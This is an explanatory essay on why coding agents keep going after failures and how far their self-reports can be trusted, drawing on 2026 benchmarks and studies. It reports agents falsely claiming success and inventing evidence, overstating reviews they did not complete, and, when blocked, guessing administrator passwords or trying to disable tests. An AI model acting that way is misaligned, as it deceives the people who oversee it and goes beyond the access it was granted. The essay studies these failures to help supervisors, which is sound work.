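The booking page assistant didn't behave like Staw's students. It dropped each explanation after one failure, whereas a person escalating a commitment would have kept rewriting the time-zone code. The only belief it held on to was that its next change would work, and it became surer of that. Models that repeat an answer after learning that it is wrong look more like people who escalate, but they may repeat it because they have no better answer.

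Staw's students had a reason to defend their choice, since a bad decision reflects on the person who made it. A language model has no savings or career to lose, and its failed attempts use up the user's time and money. But it learned to write from text in which people defend their decisions, and its context records what it has proposed. It could therefore write like someone justifying a mistake without having anything to protect. If so, its behaviour should depend heavily on the role and wording in the prompt. That would fit the results for o4-mini, which reallocated in the first study but stuck with the failing division in the last.

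The explanation based on losses also seems to depend on the prompt. When gpt-oss-120B wasn't told it was in a framing study, it made nearly the same choices whether Bose described outcomes as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the effect, its choices differed by 62 points on the textbook problem, more than people's do. Bose tested only one textbook problem and one invented one, so other problems might give a different result. But if a model doesn't react to losses in ordinary prompts, avoiding a loss wouldn't explain why it keeps working after repeated failures.

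Each human finding suggests an experiment that would separate these possibilities.

| Finding in people | Test for a model with several failed attempts |
|---|---|
| People fund their own failing choice more than one they inherited | Attribute the same attempts to the model or to another assistant |
| People who picked an option may simply have preferred it | Compare approaches the model picked with inherited ones it says it would have picked |
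| Money already spent encourages people to continue | Change the reported cost of the earlier attempts, but nothing about the remaining work |
| People want to finish what is nearly done | Describe the job as 10% or 90% complete, with the same work left to do |
| People take risks to avoid a certain loss | Describe stopping as accepting a loss or as saving the remaining budget |
| Bettors grow surer once they have placed a bet | Ask for confidence just before and just after the model submits a fix |

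Each test should record the model's estimate of how likely its approach is to work and whether it continues when it could switch or stop. A model that continues more often without becoming more confident would resemble the company that gambles to avoid a certain loss. If its confidence also rises, self-justification becomes a more plausible explanation. If its confidence rises but it doesn't continue more often, the bettors are the better comparison.

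Handing a decision to someone new is a common remedy for escalation in organisations. In a 1997 study of 132 Californian banks, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers left. New managers have less reason to defend the old loans, but they also have a reason to blame their predecessors. Banks in trouble may also replace their managers anyway.

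The equivalent for a model is to pass the job to a new chat or a different model. Restarting often helps with debugging, but it also removes the failed attempts from the context. A test of the human explanation has to give the new model the entire record, labelled as someone else's work. Xiao and Yu's result suggests that the label would make little difference, at least to what the model searched for next.

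## Can an agent's report on its own work be trusted after failures?

A coding agent's report that it succeeded is only weak evidence that it did, though its admissions of failure are more trustworthy. Success is less likely after earlier failures, so a report of success is then more often false.

Supervisors use these reports to decide whether to accept the work, let the agent continue, or help it. The programmer with the booking page could reload it and look at the dates. But an agent that has worked for hours may have changed dozens of files, and its final message may be all that anyone reads. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by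 a missing database column.

That agent may have been mistaken about its work, as the booking page assistant was about the date picker. A different fault is carrying on despite good evidence of being stuck. The assistant would have done this if it had found that the error came from a server it couldn't reach, then rewritten the page again. Worse, an agent's report can contradict its own record. The assistant might write that it had opened the page and seen the right dates when it had never opened the page.

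### What a report of success is worth

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 long programming projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. One project takes an interpreter for the Lua programming language through five successive versions. Tests that are mostly hidden from the agent determine whether each step passes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 57% of its steps but completed a whole project without a failure in only 18.5% of its runs.

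Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without telling it which steps had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent had reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. It had done the same in 73% of passed steps. Such a report is therefore only 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the effect this should have on a supervisor's estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

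odds after the report = odds before × (0.73 / 0.52)

If the supervisor gave the step a 30% chance of passing, the odds were 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The report raises them to 0.60, or a chance of about 38%. To raise the chance from 30% to 90%, a report would have to be 21 times as likely after a success as after a failure.

| Chance of success beforehand | After a report of completion with no shortcoming | After any other ending |
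|---|---|---|
| 14% | 19% | 8% |
| 30% | 38% | 19% |
| 50% | 58% | 36% |
| 80% | 85% | 69% |

The other endings include reports that name a problem and runs that stop without a report. The 14% in the top row is how often agents passed a step immediately after failing one. If reports are as informative after a failure as at other times, a supervisor should still expect about four in five of these steps to have failed when they are reported as complete.

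Some models' reports are more informative than others'. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion without reservations, the step had passed 74% of the time. This implies a likelihood ratio of just over 2, enough to raise the probability that a step passed from 30% to 48%. Grok 4.7 passed 18% of the steps it reported as complete, compared with 14% of its steps overall. Claude Opus 5.5 named a gap in its work on 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 on 52%, while no other model did so on more than 37%.

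Some of the false reports are less serious than they sound, because the tests gave no partial credit. In projects about making code faster, 88% of the failed steps produced correct output but ran no faster than a reference solution.

If an agent reports success nearly every time, its reports carry almost no information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

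Agents' admissions of incomplete work are more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, compares the coding agents' final reports with the record of what they did. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, and an agent that admits one gap may have missed others, but a supervisor has little reason to doubt the admission itself.

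### Mistakes the agent doesn't notice

Many of the false reports in *Multi-step SWE* look like genuine mistakes. Agents seldom ran out of time and typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered such layouts, compared with 22 hidden ones. An agent's own tests can be even less helpful, because an agent that has misread the specification will write the same misreading into its tests.

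*FeatureArc* (2026), which also has agents build on their own code, found that in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how mistakes developed in 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025. The models worked by typing commands into a terminal and reading the output. With help from a language model, two people went through each run and marked the error that decided its outcome. The median error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In 58% of the runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the error but ignored, forgot or misread it.

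One agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23. If a supervisor had asked for a progress report at step 15, the agent would probably have said that everything was going well. Asking it to be more honest wouldn't have helped, because it didn't know the command had failed.

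It isn't always clear whether an agent has made a mistake or disregarded the evidence. In another *Multi-step SWE* run, an error-checking program flagged 11 problems in the code, and the agent judged them acceptable. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Such signals appeared about equally often in both groups.

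### Stuck and carrying on

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they can't finish a task. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, adds obstacles to 102 solvable software repairs. Some obstacles clear after a retry, and some prevent only testing, but six kinds need outside help. For each of these six, the researchers specified what evidence an agent needed to conclude that it was blocked. If the source code was read-only, for instance, the agent had to try an edit that was refused, and then either see that somebody else owned the files or fail to change their permissions.

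The full experiment had 19,371 runs by eight models. When the agents needed outside help, they collected enough evidence of the problem in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up their budget, normally 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or tried to disable the tests. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked.

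The researchers then added a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Before the tool was added, agents could already stop by submitting their work as unverified, but many didn't.

The benchmark shows that these agents' context contained evidence that they were stuck, but not whether they recognised it. With the tool, they stopped much earlier even though they collected the evidence no sooner, which suggests that many of them could recognise that they were stuck. However, the instructions may also have taught them what the evidence meant.

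One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the new tool, so the researchers added a program that detected combinations of errors indicating a blocked task and reminded the model to review what it could still do. On a new set of blocked tasks, this raised the share of runs in which the model asked for help from 16% to 43%. Some of this model's trouble therefore seems to have been in recognising the problem rather than acting on it.

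### Reports that contradict the record

In 26% of the failed terminal runs, the agent claimed success and made up evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues describe this fabrication as a response to failure rather than a cause of it, because 84% of it began at or after the point where the run could no longer be saved. But they identified that point in hindsight, as the step after which the agent made no successful correction. An agent that has started to invent results has probably stopped looking for the real fault, so fabrication would tend to begin at or after that point even if the task could still have been saved.

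The clearest evidence of false reports comes from a task the agents could have finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report the scope of their review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

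Only 366 runs covered every file, while another 409 falsely claimed they had. Even if all 366 had also claimed a complete review, fewer than half of those claims would have been true. Runs with a false claim missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file.

The agent had access to a record of which files it had opened, so lack of information doesn't explain these claims. But an agent may write a plausible summary without checking the record, which is different from intending to mislead. The rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues built demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

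In real coding sessions, agents seem to exaggerate their results more often than they invent actions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13% misdescribed what the agent had done or observed, such as when an agent reported 14 pending items on a list that had 10. But users may notice a broken feature more easily than an action that never took place, so invented actions could be more common than these figures suggest.

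### Does stated confidence still carry information?

A supervisor could ask the agent how confident it is instead of whether it has finished. There is some reason to take the answer seriously, because confidence affects what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* demonstrated this by steering the activations of Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

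The steering pattern came from comparing answers by how strongly the model preferred them to abstaining. Adding the pattern may therefore have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence in the answers. The paper's statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome that confidence is meant to explain.

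Whether a model answers also depends on how confident it needs to be before answering. Without any instruction about a threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its token probabilities implied a confidence of about 77%. Telling it to use a higher threshold made it abstain more. Agents that carry on when they are stuck may likewise doubt that they will succeed but have a very low threshold for continuing. This could explain why the option to ask for help changed their behaviour so much, although nobody has tested the idea on agents.

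In all four models, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after controlling for token probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, which fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more closely than correctness.

Models may have better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes on three families of small open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered questions correctly over 50 tries. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below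 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has an internal signal of its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

The link between confidence and accuracy also depended on how the model was asked for its confidence. When the model rated its chances without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the directions were largely opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This is a reason to ask for a rating separately from the work, though the experiment used short-answer questions rather than long tasks.

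Stated confidence can be informative even when the probe directions are perpendicular, because two probes can read different patterns and still make related predictions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small forecasting model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.76 for both. But the model was overconfident. Forecasts given 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and those given 75% were right 44% of the time.

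A supervisor could use an agent's stated confidence to decide which of twenty finished tasks to check first, but shouldn't treat it as a probability. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using stated confidence this way, provided that separate data show it tracks correctness. Rewarding calibration during training can also bring stated confidence closer to actual success rates. Neither approach is safe to rely on after several failures without new data, because the remaining tasks are harder and may be harder to tell apart.

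### Tests the agent didn't write

An independent test can be much stronger evidence than an agent's report. If a test passes 95% of working fixes and 10% of broken ones, its likelihood ratio is 9.5, so a pass raises a 30% chance of success to 80%. A typical report of completion raises it to 38%. For the booking page, the test could make an appointment on a known date and check which day it appears on.

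An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for independent checks. In *FeatureArc*, the pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's final tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. Successful agents in *Multi-step SWE* often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program. One agent updated a software component without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. It found the difference by comparing the program with the original, then reversed the update. Another agent made the same update but didn't make the comparison, and its step failed.

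Outside tests can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues cite a review in which OpenAI's annotators flagged 61% of a sample of software tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions. A test should also examine the result itself. In the browser experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to an online shop and received a forged message that the request had succeeded. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

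### Fresh reviewers

When no good test exists, another model can review the work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a review in a new session worked better than repeated review in the session that produced the work. However, *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) notes that a reanalysis left it unclear whether a review in a new session was better than a single review in the original one. A new reviewer can also be overconfident. The raters in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident, but they gave lower ratings when prompted to look for bugs.

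Models that review code also miss faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, correctly diagnosed 75% of defects. Reviewers seldom ran the code, and they sometimes accepted what its author had written about it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described its intended behavior.

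A supervisor can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the original task and the code, without the agent's account of its success, and asking the reviewer to run the program. This advice follows from how the reviewers failed, but it needs testing. The reviewer would also still see any misleading comments in the code.

### When to stop retrying

Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is greater than the time it takes to try out divided by the time a working fix would save. If a fix would save the programmer an hour and each attempt takes her ten minutes to try out, the chance has to be above one in six, or 17%. In the earlier example with 100 bugs, attempts succeeded 45%, 23% and 13% of the time in the first three rounds, so she should stop after the second unless something new suggests that the third will go better.

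Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries from a decisive error took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. They suggest limiting recovery effort, but a 5-step limit would have cut off nearly half of the successful recoveries.

A supervisor who allows another attempt also has to decide whether to clear the context first. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that clearing it always helps. It found that treating attempts as independent overestimated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 points, and attributes the gap to errors left in the context. But its model ignores differences in task difficulty, which would produce a gap by themselves. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), agents retried failed repairs with or without a record of the first attempt. Results tended to be better with the record, but none of the differences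 was statistically significant. A reasonable compromise is to start a new session with a short list of what the agent tried and what happened.

When the agent reaches its limit, it should be able to hand the problem to someone else. Chen and colleagues found that having this option sometimes made agents give up too soon. In ten runs, an agent asked for help with a fault that would have cleared after another try, and nine of those runs used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The requests for help nearly always described the obstacle clearly, but 36% left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. The form for requesting help should therefore include a field for this information.

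### Asking for evidence instead of certainty

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent claiming success should state which version of the work it means, how it checked that version, where the supporting record is, and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. The agent could accurately have reported that the plugin passed the test with the stand-in but hadn't yet been tried in the real program.

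The programmer could likewise ask the booking page assistant what it ran, what date appeared, and which causes it hasn't ruled out, instead of whether it is sure. If it has only read the code, a truthful answer would show her that it said "guaranteed" without testing anything.

Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether reports of this kind lead people to make better decisions. The agents in the file-review experiment had to explain how they scoped their reviews, and many still gave a false account. An agent can also invent the evidence it retypes, so taking evidence from the log of commands and results is safer.

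Yang and colleagues built software that compares each claim in an agent's report with the agent's record. On 2,356 claims, it flagged 87% of those that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. They warn that training agents to satisfy such a detector might teach the agents to evade it. The detector can also miss faults that don't show up in the record, such as a test that passed because the agent had misunderstood the task.
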